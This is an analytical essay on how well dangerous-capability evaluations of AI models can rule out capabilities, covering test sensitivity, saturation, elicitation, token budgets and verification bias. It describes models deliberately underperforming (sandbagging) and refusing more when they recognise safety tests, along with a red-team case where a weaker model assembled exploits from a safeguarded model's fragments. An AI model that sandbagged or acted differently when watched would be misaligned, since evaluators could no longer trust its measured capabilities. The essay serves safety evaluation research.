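Shared misses are less harmful here than in an any-positive screen. If all five tests miss the same capable models, the rule wrongly clears only 2% of capable models. In the worst case, each test misses different ones, and the rule wrongly clears 10%. Combined sensitivity is therefore at least 90%, even if the tests aren't independent, provided each test has a sensitivity of 98%.

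But 90% is too low for many rule-outs, and the evaluator can do better by counting the failures. The next table assumes that results are independent and that half of the models below the threshold fail each test.

| Tests failed, out of five | Capable models | Models below the threshold | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability, from a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 3.1% | 29 | 76% |
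| One | 9.2% | 15.6% | 0.59 | 6.2% |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 81.3% | 0.005 | 0.05% |

One failure barely changes the odds, because nearly a tenth of capable models also have exactly one. Two or more failures are very strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. Clearing a model only after two failures would therefore remove most of the error. It would remove less if one fault in the test set-up can make a capable model fail several tests at once. In the extreme case, where the same 2% of capable models fail all five, the ratio for two or more failures is about 0.025 instead of 0.005.

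Repeated attempts also make a test more sensitive. A capable model that passes on 90% of independent attempts will pass at least one of two attempts 99% of the time. The best of eight attempts is therefore a safer measure than their average for ruling out a capability.

### Saturation

A prerequisite test can rule out a dangerous capability only when a model fails it. Once every leading model passes, the test is saturated and can't rule out the capability in any of them. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous either, so the evaluator's estimate of the probability that it is stays close to the base rate.

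A test is saturated for ruling out dangerous capabilities once all the models clear the pass mark, even if none scores close to 100%. The biology quizzes have reached this point. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model compared beat the human experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about laboratory work with organisms that infect people. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Code World Model, an open model that did no better than other open models, was still roughly level with the experts on both this test and the text-only part of the virology quiz.

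Tests can saturate quickly. In one, a model starts from known crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and must build an attack that copies a secret file. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 8.8% of the time and Mythos Preview 70.8%. Mythos 5.1 later succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%, though the set-ups may not have been identical. The test leaves out the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser, so even a 98% success rate does not mean the model could break into an ordinary user's computer. Anthropic has already retired another test, CyberGym, in which models reproduced known flaws, because it was saturated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, nearly saturated cyber benchmarks also did not show how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

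The same has happened with tests of AI research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included tests of forecasting, training a language model and writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Models have since beaten the best human results on many of the company's automated research tests, and it did not run them for Mythos 5.1. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that when most of the autonomy tests were saturated, Anthropic based its conclusion about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

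Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, which leaves some room for higher scores. But the harder a test is, the more capable a model can be and still fail it. A prerequisite test works only if it is too hard for the tested model but easier than the dangerous capability. This range of difficulty shrinks as models approach the threshold for the dangerous capability, and models just below the threshold will pass almost any test that models just above it pass.

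An evaluator who keeps making a test harder so that models don't saturate it could end up with a test that no model passes. That test would be perfectly specific but useless, and the evaluator could mistake the failures for evidence that the models lack the dangerous capability.

### Another route to the same harm

Everything above assumes that the tested skill is a prerequisite for the harm. But a model could cause the harm in a way that doesn't need that skill, or a person could supply the missing skill.

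Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace a researcher completely, with people doing the parts it could not. The same objection applies to CoBench. A score below 85% is evidence that a model can't replace the staff, but not that it can't make them much faster, so Anthropic also tries to measure the pace of its research directly.

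Another AI model can also fill the gap. Testers from Trajectory Labs tried to get exploits out of Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards. In three sessions, a weaker model assembled the exploit from generic, defensive or educational material that Fable had written. Fable's safeguards caused the gap in that case, not a lack of ability, but an attacker could use the same approach with a model that lacked one skill.

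A test is much less useful for ruling out a capability if even a few capable models can manage without the skill it tests. Suppose one in ten capable models doesn't need the skill and fails the test, while 98% of the others pass. The test's sensitivity then falls from 98% to 88%. If half of the models below the threshold fail, the negative likelihood ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.24, which makes a failure about six times weaker as evidence that a model lacks the capability.

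Barnett and Thiergart make a broader case against relying on such tests. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one and give them time to prepare. But the precursor may not appear first. Even if it does, the time between the two may be shorter than the time between evaluations. One improvement in training may also produce both at once.

This objection applies more to forecasts about the next model than to tests of the current one. To test the current model, the prerequisite doesn't have to appear before the dangerous capability, as long as it is present whenever that capability is. If a model gains both at once, testing that model for the prerequisite will still detect the change, although testing its predecessor would have given no warning.

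A model can learn from the instructions and examples it is given, so one that narrowly fails every component test might still reach the required level while working on the real task. Evaluators should therefore give much more weight to a clear failure than to a narrow one.

The case for calling a skill a prerequisite is strongest when the skill is part of the definition of the harm. A model that can't use a computer can't run a complete cyber operation without human help. The case is weaker when the prerequisite is inferred from how human experts work. Virologists need to know how to rescue a failed experiment, but a model might avoid the experiment or leave it to someone with laboratory training. Unlike a quiz, a trial that measures how much a model helps people can test whether the model can succeed without the skill.

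### Capabilities that the tests leave out

Some dangerous capabilities get much less testing than virology or exploits. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the questions relevant to the code concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

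The six benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, common sense and social bias, but other tests do cover some of these capabilities. Anthropic uses CoBench to test AI research ability and has separate tests of whether a model can act without its monitors noticing. If a developer reports only general benchmarks, though, low scores on all six may provide no direct evidence about whether its model can self-replicate.

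Specialised tests also have gaps. Jin and colleagues' framework does not cover long autonomous tasks, cooperation between AI agents or physical action. Anthropic warns that its automated biology tests are limited in length and may not capture how general improvements make biological research more productive.

The hardest gaps to close are the ones nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that humans miss. Tests built only around the routes that human experts know would not cover such a threat.

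## Why might a capable model fail every probe?

A capable model can fail every probe, even when the probes are suitable, if one problem affects them all. Evaluators can cause such a problem by using weak prompting or tools, a small computing budget or a faulty test environment. The model may also refuse the tasks or deliberately underperform. Any of these can produce a common-cause miss, like the blind spot that kept the nine-probe screen's sensitivity below 80%.

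### InterCode-CTF: from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a hacking competition for high-school students. In each task, a model types commands into a computer to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues published the first scores in 2023, in *Language Agents as Hackers*. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 40 tasks with a plain prompt and a limit of ten turns, where a turn is one command and its output. Yang and colleagues concluded that such models could not yet carry out multi-step hacking tasks "out-of-the-box".

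*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists two later scores. Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 tasks the company considered usable. In September, the *EnIGMA* paper reported that its agent, which had special tools for debugging programs and connecting to servers, had solved 72 of 100. Turtayev and colleagues' own agent then solved 81 of 85, or 95%, without such tools. It wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, and had 30 turns and five attempts per task.

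Part of the rise came from newer models, but Turtayev and colleagues also ran a single model, GPT-4o, in several set-ups.

| Set-up for GPT-4o | Tasks solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 10 turns, short memory of earlier turns | 26 (31%) |
| The same, with ten attempts | 43 (51%) |
| Five attempts, 30 turns, planning, more tools and full memory | 79 (93%) |

At least 53 of the 59 failures in the first row therefore disappeared when only the elicitation changed. An evaluator who had counted the 59 failures as separate pieces of evidence would have been very confident that GPT-4o lacked an ability it had.

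No single improvement explains the gain. Starting from the agent that solved 81 tasks, Turtayev and colleagues undid one change at a time, and each reversal reduced the number of tasks solved by between two and eight. The number fell most when they switched off a feature that helped the model write its commands and answers in the right format. They also replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini for everything except planning. That agent still solved 71 tasks, far more than GPT-4o had solved in the poor set-up.

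Some models may have seen the answers during training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, but it answered seven of those so quickly that the tasks were probably just easy. Nine tasks are too few to account for the rise from 26 to 79.

OpenAI's own tests that year gave a much lower figure. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model solved 19% of high-school-level hacking tasks when given ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use. OpenAI used a different set of tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from elicitation.

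Testers could still raise a model's score cheaply in 2025. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 36 of the InterCode tasks. It solved 58% of them in a single attempt, and less than $36 of extra computing raised that to over 81%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its instructions after each failure. The higher figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. That is a fair measure for an attacker who can start again after a failure, but not for one facing a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords.

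By then the benchmark was too easy for leading models. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported that scores barely changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 and called the benchmark "largely saturated." Researchers still use it to test small models that run on local computers, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

Extra training can raise scores too. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Qwen-2.5-32B solved 2.5% of a set of hacking tasks, while QwQ, which has the same base model but more training in reasoning, solved 10%. This training may have brought out an existing ability or added a new one. The distinction hardly matters for an open model, because an attacker could also do the training.

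Weak elicitation affects every probe run with the same prompts and software. Evaluators can look for it by trying a different set-up and reading records of failed attempts. In Turtayev and colleagues' records, some agents had found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

Outsiders often can't check which settings a test used. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was on. Small losses from different settings also add up. In one of their illustrations, nine settings each reduce a model's performance by a tenth, which leaves 39% of its original performance if the losses multiply.

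### Budgets that run out

Most evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, with a limit below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could take over the network with more tokens.

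AISI and Irregular tested larger token budgets on separate, private sets of hacking tasks, and both found that recent models could make good use of the extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which is affordable, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each.

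AISI also estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For hacking tasks, the estimate for the leading models rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million. The 14-hour figure is presumably an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger inference compute budgets than evaluators usually allow, and the effect differed greatly between subjects.

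| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
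| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Larger budgets helped little on the two software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, though, even a budget more than 600 times the usual one hardly helped. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

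A token budget matters less when a model is far more capable than the task requires. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest single-skill hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens. A low limit is most likely to hide the ability of models just above the threshold.

If a plot of success rate against token budget is still rising at the limit, a larger budget might turn failures into successes. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated networks at 100 million. A flat curve is more reassuring but not conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve can also flatten because a limit on turns or poor handling of the model's memory stops the model from using more tokens productively.

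### Tasks that nobody could solve

A fault in the test environment makes every model fail, whatever its ability. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by solving each InterCode task by hand, first on the competition's website and then inside the test environment. About a year later, Turtayev and colleagues still excluded 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required a model that could see images, and one relied on a website whose details had changed. Wei and colleagues excluded only ten, so the teams disagreed about which tasks were solvable.

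One fault can disable many probes, as the missing internet access did. The best check is to have a person or script solve every task in the actual test environment shortly before testing the model.

Slow or unreliable computing can also make a capable model fail. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every attempt in which a single model response hit a 90-minute time limit, so that these interruptions would not count as failures.

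### Refusals and awareness of being tested

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and an automatic grader normally scores a refusal as a failure. Refusals affect every probe whose subject or wording looks dangerous, but not ordinary tests of programming or biology. Unlike most other causes, refusals are easy to see in the model's answers, so evaluators can count them.

A model may refuse more often when it appears to recognise a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B harmful requests from a safety benchmark 500 times each and read its written reasoning.

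| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Refusals |
|---|---|
| No test | 35% |
| A test of its abilities | 43% |
| A test of its safety | 80% |

The model's reasoning mentioned a test in about a third of the responses. This overstates the general rate, because Zhuang and Aranguri deliberately used the 55 requests that had produced the most awareness of being tested. More alarming requests may cause both suspicion and refusal. But even among responses to the same requests, the model complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a test of its abilities and 25% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

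The study measured refusals, not ability, but its figures can be used to estimate how refusals would affect a screen. Suppose a model would pass each of nine probes half the time if it tried. If it refuses 35% of the time, independently on each probe, it has a 3% chance of failing all nine. At an 80% refusal rate, the chance is 39%.

### Deliberate underperformance

A capable model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, by giving wrong or weak answers that look like genuine inability. It could do this on every test it recognises as a test of a dangerous ability and perform normally on everything else, in which case extra probes of the same ability would provide no further evidence about whether the model has it.

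In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators can detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained two of five models to score below their real ability on some tests. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to identify the two, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three of the others. If it had flagged none, it would have classified three correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

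Reading the models' answers and changing the prompts worked badly. Measuring the models' internal activity was more promising. This correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but it also wrongly flagged honest models that the first team had given odd habits.

Training on a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance on it. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This ambiguity matters much less for ruling out a capability, because evaluators need to know what the model can do after training, not why it scored lower before.

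The experiment was small, covering ten models, counting those in an easier practice round, and it used tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model trained to underperform may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of goals it has developed or its own reasoning during the test. Their study can't show how often that happens. In 2025 they thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time, but that offers little reassurance about today's much stronger ones.

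### How psychologists detect feigned impairment

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem with patients who might gain from appearing impaired, for instance in a compensation claim. They use performance validity tests to look for scores that are implausibly low for someone who is trying. Some are separate tests, and others are indicators built into ordinary tests of attention or memory.

Validity tests, which check whether a patient is faking, are themselves specific but insensitive. Wrongly accusing a patient of faking is a serious mistake, so psychologists set the pass marks for high specificity and let many feigners through. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* cites several studies of indicators built into attention tests. Researchers in two of them advised against using these indicators alone because of their low sensitivity.

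Psychologists combine validity indicators to catch more feigners. Erdodi (2022), in *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity*, tested an index based on how many built-in indicators a person fails and by how much. In 452 adults referred for assessment, it had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 97%, which gives a negative likelihood ratio of 0.35 / 0.97, or about 0.36. At a base rate of 10%, someone who passes still has a 4% chance of feigning, while someone who fails has a 71% chance. Even the combined index is much better at ruling feigning in than at ruling it out. Its real sensitivity may be lower than 65%, because Erdodi judged it against other validity tests, and a person who fooled both the index and those tests would count as honest.

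If five validity tests each had a specificity of 90%, and honest patients failed them independently, 41% of honest patients would fail at least one test but only 8% would fail two or more. Requiring two failures therefore flags fewer honest patients but misses more feigners. An AI evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should instead distrust a negative screen if even one check suggests that the model performed below its ability.

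These tests also overlap. In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, a study of adults being assessed for ADHD, failing one indicator usually raised the odds of failing at least one other. The strongest link multiplied the odds by about 15, with a margin of error from 2 to 112. The figures include both honest patients and feigners, so they don't show whether the indicators miss the same feigners.

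Checks of different types overlapped far less. In the same study, 28.2% of people did implausibly badly on the tests and 7.8% exaggerated their symptoms when asked about them. Only 2.8% did both, close to the 2.2% expected by chance. Two good checks for the same behaviour would have flagged the same people much more often, so these probably detected different behaviours. Passing one type of check was therefore little evidence that someone would pass the other.

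### What each remedy removes

Evaluators have several ways to stop one cause from defeating a whole screen, but each leaves some causes in place.

| Remedy | Removes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model without refusals | Open refusals | Deliberate underperformance, weak tools, small budgets, faulty tasks |
| Training on correct demonstrations of the task | Deliberate underperformance, at least in Taylor and colleagues' models | Missing tools, small budgets, faulty tasks |
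| Independent teams | One team's poor prompts, tools and errors | Habits and limits on access that the teams share |
| Varied test formats | Trouble with one format | Refusals and underperformance triggered by the subject |

The obvious first step is to remove refusals. Google let outside testers of Gemini 2.5 turn its safety filters down or off, but that does not undo refusals trained into the model itself. Training against refusals goes further, but Taylor and colleagues found that it neither removed nor revealed deliberate underperformance in their experiment. They also warn that it might only teach a model to stop refusing openly and underperform less visibly instead.

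Training the model on the task is the most powerful of the four remedies, and the most demanding. Training on demonstrations of tasks where a model was not underperforming did not restore its performance on the tasks where it was, so a screen of nine different probes may need nine kinds of demonstration. For the most dangerous tasks, a correct demonstration may be hazardous to write or beyond the evaluators' skill.

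Too much training can also lower a model's scores. Wei and colleagues trained their model on 33 records of its own successes. Five passes through the records improved its scores no matter how many attempts they allowed. After ten passes, its answers were less varied, which lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

Independent teams helped with InterCode-CTF, where a new team got much better performance from the models than earlier teams had. But separate teams can share assumptions, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared gaps in their knowledge of geometry. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed, so many teams could all have missed the same successes. Teams may also have the same limited access. Google's outside testers chose their own methods, but all of them worked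 with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and could not examine its internals. If no team can train the model, adding teams does little to counter deliberate underperformance.

Using varied formats protects against problems like the answer-formatting issue that made Turtayev and colleagues' agent fail eight tasks. It helps less if a model reacts to the subject of a test, since a quiz and a practical exercise about the same virus may both look like safety tests. Different formats also need different token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens over separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in a computer environment.

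The more of the blind spot a remedy removes, the more it improves the screen. Suppose no probe can detect a fifth of capable models, half of them because of small budgets, a quarter because of refusals and a quarter because of deliberate underperformance. As in the nine-probe example, the negative likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.20. Removing refusals lowers this limit to 0.15, and also raising the budgets lowers it to 0.05. At a base rate of 10%, the lowest possible residual probability falls from 2.2% to 1.6% and then to 0.6%. Only the two remedies together bring it below 1%. These shares are invented, and an evaluator who doesn't know the real ones can't assume that the untreated cause is small.

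## How could anyone know how sensitive an AI screen is?

Evaluators can measure an AI screen's sensitivity only on models known to be capable, just as doctors can measure a medical test's sensitivity only on patients known to be ill. Early results from a few known cases can be badly wrong, as doctors learned from a bedside test for meningitis.

### The jolt test

In the jolt test, a patient with a headache turns their head from side to side two or three times a second. The test is positive if the headache gets worse. Uchihara and Tsukagoshi introduced it in 1991 after trying it on 54 patients with fever and headache. The test was positive in 33 of the 34 patients with raised white-cell counts in their spinal fluid, and in 8 of the 20 others. These figures give a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 60% and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.05.

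Attia and colleagues warned in 1999 that the sample was small, but still advised that a negative result "essentially excludes meningitis" in patients with fever and headache. By 2020 there were nine studies, covering 1,161 patients. *Jolt accentuation of headache as a test for acute meningitis*, a Cochrane review, pooled them and put the sensitivity at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 86%. The pooled specificity was 70%, so the negative likelihood ratio is about 0.49. A negative result therefore only halves the odds of meningitis, whereas the 1991 figures implied that it divides them by 20. Cochrane rated all this evidence as very low certainty.

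The individual studies report very different sensitivities. *Jolt accentuation of headache* (Afhami, Dehghan Manshadi and Rezahosseini, 2017) lists figures from 6%, in a study of 190 patients, to 100%, in a study of 14. In the paper's own study in Tehran, the test detected 40 of 64 cases.

Chance cannot explain the fall from 97%. The 95% confidence interval for 33 out of 34 runs from about 85% to 99.9%. If the test's true sensitivity in the 1991 patients had been 65%, the probability of it catching at least 33 of the 34 would have been about 1 in 100,000. Either the later patients were different or the later doctors did the test differently.

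The 1991 sample was narrow. Uchihara and Tsukagoshi excluded anyone with an altered mental status, almost none of their patients had bacterial meningitis, and one doctor did all the examinations. Afhami and colleagues attribute the 1991 result to the small sample and the many viral cases. But in their own data the test detected 79% of patients whose spinal fluid contained mostly neutrophils, the usual pattern in bacterial disease, and only 49% of those with mostly lymphocytes, which are more typical of viral disease and tuberculosis, so a sample with many viral cases should have made the test look less sensitive. They also note that the test often misses tuberculous meningitis, which made up 30 of the 99 cases in the study that found 6% sensitivity. Even if the test missed all 30, it detected at most 6 of the other 69. Nobody has fully explained the differences between the studies' results.

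A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling patients from one group, but not for differences between groups, which caused the larger error here. Similarly, an AI screen that caught 33 of 34 capable models could be less sensitive when used on the next generation of models.

### How many capable models it takes

Even if every capable model were a random draw from the same group, an evaluator would need many of them. A screen with sensitivity s catches n capable models in a row with probability sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 95%, the run has to be so long that a less sensitive screen would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

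0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The evaluator therefore needs 59 detections without a miss. A single miss raises the number considerably.

| Sensitivity to show, with 95% confidence | Capable models needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

For a run without misses, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After n cases with no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can't exclude a complication rate of 3%. They took the rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's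 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

AI evaluators have far fewer than 59 known cases. If an evaluator had only two, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a screen caught both, the lower limit on the screen's sensitivity would be 22%. If it caught ten out of ten, the lower limit would be 74%.

These lower limits are cautious. An evaluator could instead use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of missing the next capable model at 1 in 12 after ten detections out of ten. With a base rate of 10% and no false alarms, a model that tests negative would then have a 0.9% chance of being capable, compared with 2.8% if the sensitivity is 74%. But the rule starts by treating every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which may be too optimistic for a screen made of insensitive probes. Both calculations also assume that the next capable model is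 like the first ten.

### Related models are not separate cases

An evaluator with few capable models learns little more about a screen's sensitivity by testing several versions of the same one. Two versions share most of their training, so the screen will probably catch both or miss both.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different developers, and these are the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities.

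Researchers disagree about how much a shared family matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. It estimated that the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs on estimation questions, where the errors of any two models had a correlation of roughly 0.65. In both studies, choosing models from different families removed at most part of the overlap.

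These studies measured which questions models get wrong, not which capable models a screen misses. Still, if models fail the same questions, capable models are likely to fail the same probes. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost. If n models come in families of m, and r is the correlation between detections within a family:

effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

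Suppose a screen is tested on 60 capable models from six families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 models then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the screen catches all 60, the lower limit on its sensitivity is about 76%, compared with 95% if the models were independent.

### What could prove that a model is capable?

All of this assumes that evaluators can tell which models are capable. Conclusive evidence would be the harm itself, which nobody can stage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that evaluators can't see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such tests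 "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

Measuring a screen's sensitivity requires only models confirmed to have the dangerous capability. A long exercise on a simulated company network can identify such models, and an evaluator can then count how many of them a shorter screen would have caught.

Biology has no safe equivalent of the whole task. The closest is an uplift trial, in which researchers give one group access to AI models and compare its performance with that of a group without access.

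### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day, five days a week, on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

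The study gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Neither group received protocols or training in the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

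Other results favored the group with AI. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with AI reached the step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

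The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial therefore had a sensitivity of 36% as a test for a doubling of the odds. If its false-alarm rate was 5%, a non-significant result has a negative likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.95, or about 0.67, so it is only slightly stronger evidence than one failed probe with 30% sensitivity. The confidence interval is more informative because it makes a very large effect unlikely. But an increase from 6.6% to 17% would still fit the data, and an increase of that size could matter a great deal if many people tried.

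The participants may also not have got the most out of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. People with more practice, or with the stronger models released since, could do better, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. Their study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder.

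This trial can help check a cheap probe's specificity but not its sensitivity, which has to be measured on models that a trial has shown to be capable. One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had beaten most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the trial's finding of no large effect is correct, that high score was a false alarm, which would count against the test's specificity. The participants also used several models, so eight weeks of work gave only one case. Fifty-nine trials of this size would need about 9,000 participants, and every trial would have to find that the models helped.

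Earlier trials can't show how sensitive an AI screen is. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies of how AI helps people with biology tested planning or finding information, and the few that included hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants.

### Misses that nobody looks for

Because such trials are expensive, an evaluator might run one only when a cheap probe is positive. This saves money but makes it impossible to measure the probe's sensitivity, because the evaluator never learns how many capable models the probe missed. Suppose a probe with a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 99% tests 1,000 models, 100 of them capable. It flags 30 of the capable models and 9 of the others. The evaluator runs trials on those 39 and never finds out that 70 of the 961 models that tested negative are also capable.

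| | Capable | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Probe positive, trial run | 30 | 9 |
| Probe negative, no trial | 70 | 891 |

The evaluator sees only the first row, which contains 30 models known to be capable. The probe detected all 30, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. It also missed 70 capable models, but those are in the row that nobody checked.

Statisticians call this verification bias. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes how it arises in medicine. When doctors scan for spreading cancer, for instance, they can take tissue only from the spots the scan shows, because they wouldn't know where to cut if the scan were clear.

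In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that uses the patients who tested negative but still got the reference standard to estimate how many of the other negative patients were ill. If the AI evaluator ran the trial on 100 of the 961 negative models, chosen at random, about 7 would turn out to be capable. Scaling these 7 up to all 961 negatives gives 67 misses and a sensitivity of 30 / 97, or 31%, which is close to the truth. Adding the 7 to the 30 known cases without scaling would give 30 / 37, or 81%. The corrected estimate is still rough because 7 out of 100 is a small count, and its margin of error runs from 18% to 52%.

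The correction assumes that models with the same probe result are chosen for the trial at random. An evaluator who picks the negative models that look most suspicious will overestimate the misses, and one who picks small models because they are cheap to study will probably underestimate them. De Groot and colleagues point out that evaluators can't test this assumption from the data alone.

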